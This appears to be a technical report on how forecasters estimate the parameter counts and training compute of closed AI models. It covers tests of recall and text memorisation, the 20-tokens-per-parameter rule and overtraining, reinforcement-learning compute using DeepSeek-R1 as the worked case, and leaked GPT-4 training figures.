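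Even the wide interval is probably too narrow for an unfamiliar model. Li excluded open models from the calibration if they refused unusually often or if post-training had damaged their recall. Forecasters can't be sure that a closed model doesn't have the same problems. Some of the errors on open models are very large:

- DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score implies 1.5 trillion.
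- DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Its score implies 2.2 trillion with reasoning on and 181 billion with it off.
- Hermes 3 405B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, scores like a model with 22 billion.

Among open models of the same size, newer ones recall hardly more facts than older ones. Their factual recall scores rise by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while their scores on GPQA Diamond rise by about 2 points a month. Benjamin and Lawrence tried several other ways of fitting the data and still found almost no change in recall over time. A forecaster can therefore compare an old closed model with a new open one without making the large correction for better methods that a compute estimate needs.

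### Completing famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures how well a model can continue texts that appear in almost every developer's training data. Nikolić chose 37 such texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. He gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 words and asked for the next word, with reasoning switched off. Larger models tend to predict more of the words correctly.

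Nikolić combined the results into one number per model and fitted a curve relating it to size, using 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The fit has an R² of 0.95. When he left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

Nikolić also compared models in pairs. If a closed model does significantly better than a dense open model across the texts, it is probably larger. On the 19 open models, about 90% of these judgments were correct. His lower bound for a closed model's size is either half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model it beats, whichever is higher.

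The bounds are deliberately cautious because the closed models may be mixtures of experts, while the curve comes only from dense models. Nikolić checked the method on 16 open mixtures of experts. The bound never exceeded the true size, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of that size, so no single multiplier can turn a bound into an estimate. Sixteen successes don't rule out occasional failures. For one model with 176 billion parameters, the curve gave 302 billion, and the bound stayed below the true size only because it is half the curve's value.

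The method assumes that developers haven't suppressed their models' recall of famous texts. If a closed lab trained its model not to reproduce books, for example because of copyright concerns, the bound would be too low.

### Where the estimates overlap

The table compares the two memory-based methods' estimates, in billions of total parameters. Some of the first method's estimates come from applying its formula to the published scores.

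| Model | Known size | Li, estimate | Nikolić, curve | Nikolić, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 670 | 150 | 434 | 405 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 333 | 118 | 111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 35 | 37 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 390 | 139 | 111 |
| GPT-4.1 | not published | 2,200 | 122 | 111 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | not published | 500 | 21 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not published | 1,300 | 866 | 433 |
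| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not published | 28 | 99 | 49 |

Neither method is consistently more accurate for the three open models, and both put Scout at about a third of its true size. The methods disagree most about OpenAI's models. The fact test's estimate is 18 times the text curve's for GPT-4.1 and 24 times for GPT-4.1 mini. Both estimates could be true, because a model with at least 111 billion parameters could have 2.2 trillion, but a forecaster who needs a single figure would get very different answers from the two methods.

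For Claude Haiku 4.5, the lower bound of 49 billion parameters is above the fact-based estimate of 28 billion. Refusals probably explain this, since Li says his test underestimates the Haiku models. The bound is still within the estimate's 3.2x margin.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a lower bound of 111 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence for Nikolić's suggestion that OpenAI may have stopped increasing the size of its models. All three bounds come from the pairwise comparison, which can only return the size of one of the 19 open models, none of which has between 124 and 405 billion parameters. The three models could therefore differ severalfold in size and still get the same bound.

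GPT-4o is the best case for combining the methods. Price and speed suggest 100 to 400 billion parameters, the fact test suggests 120 billion to 1.2 trillion, and the famous texts suggest at least 111 billion. All three estimates are consistent with a total of about 120 to 400 billion, assuming the tested versions are the same size.

### From size to training compute

Even if we knew a model's exact total parameter count, we wouldn't know how many parameters are active for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 3% of its parameters for each token, Llama 4 Scout uses 16%, and a dense model uses all of them. If GPT-4o has 200 billion total parameters, it could have anywhere from 6 billion to 200 billion active ones. Price and speed could narrow that range if we knew OpenAI's hardware, batch sizes and margins.

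Estimating training compute also requires the number of training tokens, which none of these methods measures. The large open runs from Llama 3.1 405B onwards used about 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Combining that range with 6 to 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4o gives 5 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of nearly 90 before rounding.

The size estimates still help check Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A dense model with 200 billion parameters would reach that total with about 32 trillion tokens, which is plausible. If GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters but activates the same share of them as DeepSeek-V3, or about 11 billion, it would need nearly 600 trillion tokens, 14 times as many as any of those open runs used. So either GPT-4o activates a much larger share of its parameters than DeepSeek's models do, or its own pretraining took much less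 compute than Epoch AI estimated.

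## How training small models on extra data distorts compute estimates

When forecasters have estimated a closed model's size but not its number of training tokens, a common shortcut is to assume that the lab used the compute-optimal amount, about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute then depends only on the number of active parameters, N:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

For a model with 100 billion active parameters, this means 2 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But developers now usually train on far more data. With 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3, the same model would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3, it would take 2.2 × 10²⁵. So training compute for a model of this size could vary 18-fold.

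### Where the 20-to-1 rule comes from

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the model size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Earlier researchers had recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should each grow by a factor of about 3.2.

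DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much compute as training the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

One of their three methods was to fit a loss formula like the one Ho and colleagues used, but with the actual numbers of parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

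loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The best split of compute between parameters and data is the point where 1% more of either would reduce loss by the same amount. Because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows.

The values that Hoffmann and colleagues published for this formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted their other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a plot and refitted the formula. The original fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

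loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

This again gives a ratio of around 20 training tokens per parameter. At 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the best model has about 310 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion training tokens.

### Why a company with many users departs from the rule

The 20-to-1 rule ignores the cost of running the model after training. A smaller model is cheaper for every token it later reads or writes, so a company with many users may save money by overtraining, which means using more data than is compute-optimal for the model's size. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, keep the loss fixed and minimise the total compute for training and use:

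total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

T is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime. The problem has no neat algebraic solution, so it was solved numerically. The developer shrinks the model, adding training data to keep its quality the same, and stops when further shrinking would add more training compute than it saves in use. For a model as good as a compute-optimal one with 30 billion parameters, and a lifetime use of 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which reduces total compute by 28%.

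Under the corrected formula, moderate overtraining takes little extra compute. Halving a compute-optimal model's size multiplies the part of the loss due to having too few parameters by 2^0.3478, or 1.27. To compensate, the developer needs 2.5 times as many tokens. With half the parameters and 2.5 times the tokens, the smaller model takes 26% more compute to train. The table repeats this calculation for smaller models. Its last column gives the lifetime use, as a multiple of the training tokens, at which each size minimises Sardana and colleagues' total.

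| Size relative to the optimum | Training tokens relative to the optimum | Tokens per parameter | Training compute for the same loss | Lifetime use that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1× | 20 | 1× | none |
| Half | 2.5× | 100 | 1.26× | 2.4× |
| A third | 6.3× | 380 | 2.1× | 5.6× |
| A quarter | 18× | 1,400 | 4.5× | 11× |

Below about 15% of the optimal size, the formula implies that no amount of data is enough to make up for the smaller size. The estimates also become less certain as models get smaller. At 30% of the optimal size, the blog post *beyond chinchilla* (2024) estimates about 100% extra compute, which is roughly what Hoffmann and colleagues' original values give. The corrected formula gives 160%.

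The compute penalty for extreme overtraining is probably even higher than estimated. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling, but formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much the extra data would help.

Counting operations understates the incentive to overtrain, because chips can be much less efficient at generating text than at training. Sardana and colleagues assume 50% utilization for training and 1%, the low end of the range they cite, for generation. For a 70-billion-parameter compute-optimal model that processes 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime, total compute is 1.3% above the minimum, but total cost in dollars is 36% above the minimum cost.

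*Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* objects that developers would have to know how much a model will be used over its lifetime before training it. This makes the exact optimum hard to find, but a company with an established product needs only a rough forecast to see that a smaller model would be worthwhile.

The case for overtraining is stronger when a model can attempt each problem many times. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fix the compute available for answering, so a model a tenth of the size gets ten times as many attempts. They count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, and find that the best models are far smaller and more overtrained than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. But their models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and in practice someone has to identify the right answer among the attempts.

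### Tokens per parameter in open models

Most of the ratios below come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*. The Llama 3 8B figure is from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and those for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are calculated from their published sizes and token counts. For the dense models, the last column uses the corrected formula to compare their training compute with that of a compute-optimal model with the same loss.

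| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter | Compute relative to compute-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 39 | 1.07× |
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 214 | 1.7× |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 554 | 554 | 2.7× |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,900 | 1,900 | 5.5× |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,500 | 4,500 | 10× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 22 | not applicable |
| Kimi K2 | 484 | 16 | not applicable |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 673 | 21 | not applicable |

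The high ratios for small models are typical. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi et al., 2026) compiles data on 257 base models with published sizes and token counts. The median for dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters was 1,040 tokens per parameter.

The formula doesn't apply to mixtures of experts, which have a different optimum. Extra experts give a model more parameters, so it's better to activate fewer parameters for each token and use the compute to train on more tokens. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that the optimal number of tokens per active parameter rises with the number of experts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that as models use a smaller share of their parameters for each token, the optimal total size rises and the optimal active size falls, at every compute budget tested.

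The best share of active parameters also depends on the task. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that activating a smaller share helps with memorization, but that reasoning gets worse when there are too few tokens per parameter. A lab short of data might therefore activate a larger share if it cares mostly about reasoning.

DeepSeek-V3's 400 tokens per active parameter therefore don't mean it was overtrained by a factor of 20, but applying the 20-to-1 rule to its active parameters would still underestimate its compute by that factor. Applying the rule to total parameters instead is unreliable. It gives 13.4 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, close to the true 14.8 trillion, and is even closer for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it would be 18 times too low for Llama 4 Scout, which used about 370 tokens per total parameter.

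In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and that recent models used 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Some of that growth probably reflects the spread of mixture-of-experts models rather than more overtraining.

### Which way the error goes

If a forecaster estimates training compute from a model's size and wrongly assumes the compute-optimal ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, the estimate is too low by a factor of the true ratio divided by 20. If GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters and all are active, this method gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate.

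Estimating a closed model's training compute from its capability also gives too low a figure, but the error is much smaller. Suppose a forecaster calculates how much compute a compute-optimal model would need to match the closed model. If the closed model is dense and was trained on 380 tokens per parameter, it used about 2.1 times that much. An estimate based on its size would be too low by a factor of 19. The capability-based estimate is closer because the model's performance already reflects most of the benefit of the extra data.

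Epoch AI's benchmark method compares closed models with open models that are themselves overtrained, so the error depends on which model is more overtrained. If a closed model is as overtrained as Llama 3 70B and the forecaster uses Llama 3.1 405B as the reference, the estimate is 1.6 times too low. If the closed model is compute-optimal and the reference is Llama 3 8B, the estimate is 5.5 times too high. A forecaster should therefore choose a reference model with a similar ratio of tokens to parameters, though they can only guess the closed model's ratio.

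### Whether closed labs overtrain more

Closed labs have good reasons to overtrain their most popular models. They serve many more users than most open developers, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A lab short of chips for serving customers gains more from a smaller model.

Open developers also have reasons to train small models on extra data. Many of their users run the models on limited hardware, and companies such as DeepSeek also sell access to their models. The open models that closed labs release don't show an obvious difference in data per parameter either. Gemma 3 27B's estimated compute of 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP implies that Google trained it on about 14 trillion tokens, or 530 per parameter. That is close to the 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a model of similar size. Google may make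 different choices for its Gemini models.

A single lab may also overtrain some models much more than others. A commenter in the discussion *65T tokens doesn't get you to 1e26 FLOP with 100B active params?* argues that GPT-4.5 could have used fewer training tokens than GPT-4o despite taking more compute. If GPT-4.5 took three times the compute but had a tenth of the tokens per parameter, it would have used about half as many tokens (√(3/10) ≈ 0.55). Both ratios are guesses, but it would make sense for OpenAI to overtrain a cheap, heavily used model more than an expensive one with fewer users.

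The supply of text also limits how much labs can overtrain their largest models. Meta trained all three Llama 3 sizes on about 15 trillion tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters fell from 1,900 for the smallest model to 39 for the largest. A dense model with a trillion parameters would need 400 trillion tokens to reach a ratio of 400. With 15 to 40 trillion tokens, its ratio would be 15 to 40, close to the compute-optimal ratio.

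It is therefore safer to assume a range for the number of tokens than for the ratio. With 15 to 40 trillion tokens, a model with 100 billion active parameters would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the highest estimate is only 2.7 times the lowest.

### Repeated and synthetic data

A lab that runs short of text can train on the same text several times. Huang and colleagues estimate that, for a 134-million-parameter model, four passes over a dataset are worth one pass over 3.0 to 3.9 times as much new text. If that holds for much larger models, a closed lab with 15 trillion good tokens could get the equivalent of 45 trillion or more from four passes. Each pass takes the same compute, so four passes would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a 100-billion-parameter model. A forecaster who knew the size of the dataset but assumed one pass would underestimate the compute by a factor of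 four.

Synthetic data also increases the supply of tokens, but the 6ND rule leaves out the compute used to generate it. If the generating model is the same size as the model being trained, generation adds about a third to the compute for training on that text once, because generating a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six. Generation adds more if the generating model is larger or the developer discards much of the output.

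Better data can also reduce the number of tokens a model needs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes the raw number of tokens from the useful information they contain, which depends on their quality, variety and repetition. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites an eightfold gain in token efficiency from filtering web pages and 7.7 times faster training from rewriting them. A closed lab with unusually good data may train on fewer tokens than open developers, in which case an estimate of its compute based on open models' token counts would be too high.

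Even open developers don't always disclose how much of their data is synthetic. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, last updated in February 2026, lists the share as undisclosed for xAI's open-weight Grok-1 and has no figure yet for Databricks's DBRX.

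## Estimating reinforcement-learning compute in closed reasoning models

Multiplying a model's size by its training tokens gives only its pretraining compute. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also go through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems. RL compute needs a separate estimate, and DeepSeek has published enough about R1 to make one.

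### What the practice costs

RL for reasoning mostly uses problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics with a known answer or code with tests. DeepSeek's method has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to each question (16 for R1).
2. A program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
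4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in the other answers less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the answers even though generating them used compute.

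Writing an answer takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six, as in pretraining. This gives

RL compute ≈ 2 × N × T + 6 × N × T = 8 × N × T

where N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens in all the practice answers.

The formula leaves out some of the compute. DeepSeek also runs each answer through an older copy of the model to keep the new one from drifting too far, which adds about two operations. Epoch AI calculates that attention in V3, R1's base model, roughly doubles the compute needed to generate answers of around 4,000 tokens, which adds another two. The figure for R1 is therefore probably closer to 12 operations than 8.

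### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, the RL-only version, was trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. That makes 512 answers a step and 5.3 million in total. DeepSeek plots the average answer length over the run but doesn't state an overall average. Epoch AI estimated from an earlier version of the chart that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over the run and reached about 8,000 by the end.

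The table applies the formula to both lengths. The last row assumes that every answer reached DeepSeek's limit, which was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that.

| Average answer length | Tokens | RL compute (FLOP) | Share of V3's pretraining compute | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 21 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 8,000 | 43 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.4% | 3.5% |
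| At the limit | 211 billion | 6.3 × 10²² | 1.9% | 17% |

So R1-Zero's RL compute was almost certainly a very small fraction of V3's pretraining compute. The fraction may be even smaller than the table suggests, because DeepSeek's figures are not fully consistent. The paper equates the 10,400 steps with 1.6 passes over the training questions, which implies 208,000 questions, but it lists only about 88,000 reasoning questions. If R1-Zero made 1.6 passes over the smaller set, it generated 2.4 times fewer answers.

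DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, or 101,000 GPU-hours, which costs $202,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Creating examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours ($10,000), and training R1 itself took 41,000 ($82,000). The total is the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported.

The later training stages improved R1's mathematics only slightly. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, the score rose from 24.7% for R1-Zero to 87.6% for R1.

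The $294,000 excludes DeepSeek's trial runs with a 30-billion-parameter model. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* reports an outside guess that developing R1 from V3 cost a few million dollars, possibly as much as $10 million.

### Why utilization was so low

R1-Zero's training took 101,000 chip-hours, in which the chips could have done 3.6 × 10²³ operations at their 16-bit peak speed. Assuming 8,000 tokens per answer, the training used 1.3 × 10²² operations, a utilization of 3.5%, compared with 35% for V3's pretraining.

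Much of the loss comes from writing answers one token at a time, which leaves the chips idle while data loads from memory. Some answers are also far longer than others, so chips can sit idle until the longest ones finish. Running code to check answers takes time, though DeepSeek overlaps this with other work. DeepSeek also moves models in and out of the chips' memory between the writing, checking and learning stages.

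Because of the low utilization, R1-Zero took 0.4% as many operations as V3's pretraining but 3.8% as many GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses the GPU-hour ratio when it gives R1-Zero's RL as 3.75% of V3's pretraining compute. Multiplying V3's FLOP by 3.75% would therefore overestimate R1-Zero's RL compute tenfold, at 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

### An estimate that was almost 50 times too high

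The first version of DeepSeek's paper, from January 2025, didn't give the number of answers the model generated at each step. Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had kept the settings from its earlier work, with 64 answers to each of 1,024 questions, or 65,536 answers a step. The real number was 512. With about 8,000 steps and 4,000 tokens per answer, Epoch AI's estimate came to 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of V3's pretraining compute and 48 times the figure above for 8,000-token answers.

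Epoch AI called these settings the biggest source of uncertainty, but the alternative it considered plausible would only have halved the estimate. Its cost estimate for this stage, about $1 million, was much closer to the actual $202,000 because it had assumed that RL would run at about the same utilization as pretraining. That assumption was roughly ten times too high, which cancelled most of the error in the number of operations. DeepSeek was unusually open about its methods, but an expert estimate of the number of operations was still off by a factor of almost 50 because two numbers were missing.

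Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* used the estimate of R1's RL compute as a possible baseline for o1. If RL compute started near that level and grew tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the largest training runs, above 10²⁶ FLOP, within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about 4x a year. Catching up would take 7 to 11 months from a starting point of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 12 to 20 months from 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

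### Other open RL runs

NVIDIA reported 140,000 H100-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model derived from Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI converts this to about 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30% utilization. At R1-Zero's 3.5% utilization, the estimate would be 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Both figures are below 1% of the compute used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B.

Microsoft used far less RL for Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion parameters. In each of 90 training steps, the model generated 8 answers to each of 64 problems. Epoch AI read a length of 10,000 tokens per answer from a chart, which gives a total of 460 million tokens. The formula then gives 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 240 times less than R1-Zero.

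NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scores about as well as R1 and o1 on benchmarks, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning also scores well. But before RL, both models were trained on worked solutions written by stronger reasoning models (R1 for NVIDIA's model and OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft's). A good score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore very weak evidence of how much RL compute a developer used.

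DeepSeek's RL spending has grown since R1. The company says V3.2's post-training budget was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that pretraining cost is for V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, compared with 147,000 for R1. But if V3.2's post-training ran at a tenth of the utilization of its pretraining, as R1-Zero's did, it could have used as little as 1% as many operations as pretraining. An estimate for V4 has to include the separate RL runs of all the specialist models that DeepSeek used to train it.

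### Whether RL scales predictably

If capability rose predictably with RL compute, forecasters could try to work backwards from a closed model's scores. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* is the largest public test of this, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours on GB200 chips. The formula for its S-shaped curve is

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ)

C is RL compute, R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the pass rate over the next 50,000. The predictions were very close to the actual pass rates.

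A developer can use such a curve to plan a run, but outsiders would struggle to estimate compute from a score even if they knew the curve. If B is 1, the model makes 75% of its possible gain with three times C_mid and 90% with nine times, so near the ceiling a small difference in score can mean a large difference in compute. The ceiling also depends on details of the recipe. In one experiment, 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a closed lab that has tested its recipe at scale may get much better results from the same RL compute.

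*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most RL runs are too short to reach the flat part of the curve. Within the range of typical runs, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as that curve. Both fits reliably predicted mathematics scores at up to twice the compute used for fitting, but were less reliable for coding and planning. Closed labs have reportedly increased RL compute about tenfold from one model to the next, far outside that twofold range.

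The 8-billion-parameter run also shows that RL compute isn't determined by model size. It took about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, on chips with 2.5 times the peak speed, even though its model has less than a quarter as many active parameters.

### Estimates for o1, o3 and Grok 4

When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending for 2024, it assumed that RL for each of the company's reasoning models took 1–30% as much compute as training the base model, which it presumed to be GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. Epoch AI chose this range by judgment, without data from OpenAI. R1-Zero's RL share is below the range when measured in operations (0.4%) but within it when measured in GPU-hours (3.8%). GPU-hours are probably the fairer comparison, because Epoch AI was estimating spending and used standard utilization figures to convert operations into dollars.

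OpenAI showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute for o1 and o3, in which the final version of o3 used ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis covered, but Epoch AI argues that it was almost certainly RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but still scored around 25%, which would be very unlikely if that compute included pretraining.

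*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* attributes a similar increase in RL compute to xAI, from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Estimating Grok 4's RL compute from this ratio requires knowing Grok 3's. If Grok 3's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, a tenfold increase means Grok 4's RL used 10% as much as Grok 3's pretraining. If Grok 3's RL used 10%, Grok 4's used as much as Grok 3's pretraining.

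Amodei's essay on DeepSeek is a possible starting point for estimating o1's RL compute. He wrote that R1 and o1 "appear to be at similar scale" and that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. R1-Zero's $202,000 is between those amounts. But he was presumably guessing from Anthropic's own results.

The table shows what these approaches imply, using Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o as the base model.

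| Assumption | o1's RL compute (FLOP) | o3's, at ten times o1's (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 took as many operations as R1-Zero | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| o1's share of base compute equals R1-Zero's (0.4%) | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| o1 is at the low end of Epoch AI's range (1%) | 3.8 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| o1 matches Epoch AI's early estimate for R1 | 6.1 × 10²³ | 6.1 × 10²⁴ |
| o3 is at the high end of Epoch AI's range (30%) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

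The highest estimate for o1 is about 90 times the lowest, but this hardly affects the estimate of its total training compute, because even in the last row RL adds only 3% to the compute used for GPT-4o. That fits Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which attributes o1's large gains over GPT-4o to a better method rather than to much more training compute. For o3, RL adds between 0.3% and 30%. Another tenfold increase in RL compute would raise that range to between 3% and 300%, so for later models RL could account for most of the uncertainty in total training compute.

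Epoch AI's rough totals of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1 and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1 don't help narrow down RL compute. Epoch AI says the o1 figure assumes GPT-4o as the base model and relatively little post-training, so the tenfold gap reflects the estimated difference in pretraining compute between GPT-4o and V3. The R1 figure also looks slightly too high, because it matches V3's pretraining compute plus the early RL estimate. The published settings give a total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1.

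### Why R1 is a poor guide to later closed models

RL budgets were still very small when R1 came out. Amodei wrote at the time that companies were working quickly to increase RL spending to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars. If they did, applying the share of compute R1 used for RL to a closed model from 2026 would greatly underestimate that model's RL compute. Nobody outside the labs knows how much their spending has grown, and Epoch AI noted that a shortage of suitable problems could have slowed the growth.

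The tasks have also changed. R1-Zero mostly answered self-contained questions, but labs now want models that can use tools and work on a task for hours. If each attempt at such a task takes 200,000 tokens, sixteen attempts take 3.2 million, which is 25 times as many as R1-Zero needed for sixteen answers of 8,000 tokens each.

The compute per token rises as well, because attention covers all the earlier text. In DeepSeek-V3, attention takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters once the text reaches 5,000 tokens, while in Llama 3 70B this happens at around 50,000. With an average of 100,000 tokens of earlier text, each new token would take about 21 times as many operations as the formula gives for V3, and about 3 times as many for Llama. Newer attention designs reduce this extra compute, but outsiders don't know which designs closed labs use.

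Utilization is the other large unknown. Denain and Wu give a range of 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. R1-Zero's utilization of 3.5% fits only the second range, though longer answers would raise it. The choice of range greatly affects cost estimates. On H100s at $2 an hour, an RL run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $28 million to $112 million at 5–20% utilization and $56 million to $560 million at 1–10%.

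Closed labs may also waste less chip-time than DeepSeek did in early 2025. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* tested a method that keeps some chips writing answers continuously while others train, and sends over the updated parameters as soon as they are ready. This cut idle time and reached about the same performance ceiling with less compute. But tasks that involve running programs or waiting for websites could leave chips idle for longer. A forecaster who knows how many GPU-hours a closed lab's RL used can therefore estimate its cost fairly well, but their estimate of the number of operations could still be off by a factor of ten.

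## Leaks, executives' statements and company accounts as checks

Occasionally a figure from inside a closed lab becomes public because someone leaks it, an executive mentions it, or the company has to publish it to sell shares. These figures are useful checks because they don't rest on an assumption about the lab's efficiency. But the people who release them usually have a reason to, and many of the figures measure something other than the compute of a single training run.

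### The GPT-4 leak

In July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out, the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were the model's design and training details. The firm sells research on the AI industry, so it gains from having exclusive information but loses if that information turns out to be wrong. It reported that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90–100 days at 32–36% utilization. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the middle of those ranges gives

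25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The extremes give 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ is in this range, but it relies on secondhand reports of this kind, so it can't confirm them. The leak also gave about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. Applying the 6ND rule to those figures gives 2.2 × 10²⁵. This agreement makes a careless error less likely, though whoever compiled the numbers could have calculated one from the others.

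SemiAnalysis put the cost of the run at $63 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in April 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The two statements are compatible, for either of two reasons:

- **Chip prices.** The leaked chip count and duration come to 54–60 million chip-hours, so $63 million implies a price of only $1.05 to $1.17 an hour. At $1.67 to $1.85 an hour, the same run would have cost $100 million.
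- **Scope.** Altman didn't say what his figure covered. If it included experiments, failed runs and salaries, the total could easily be several times the cost of the final run. At IBM's ratio of five to one, a $63 million run would mean a total of about $315 million.

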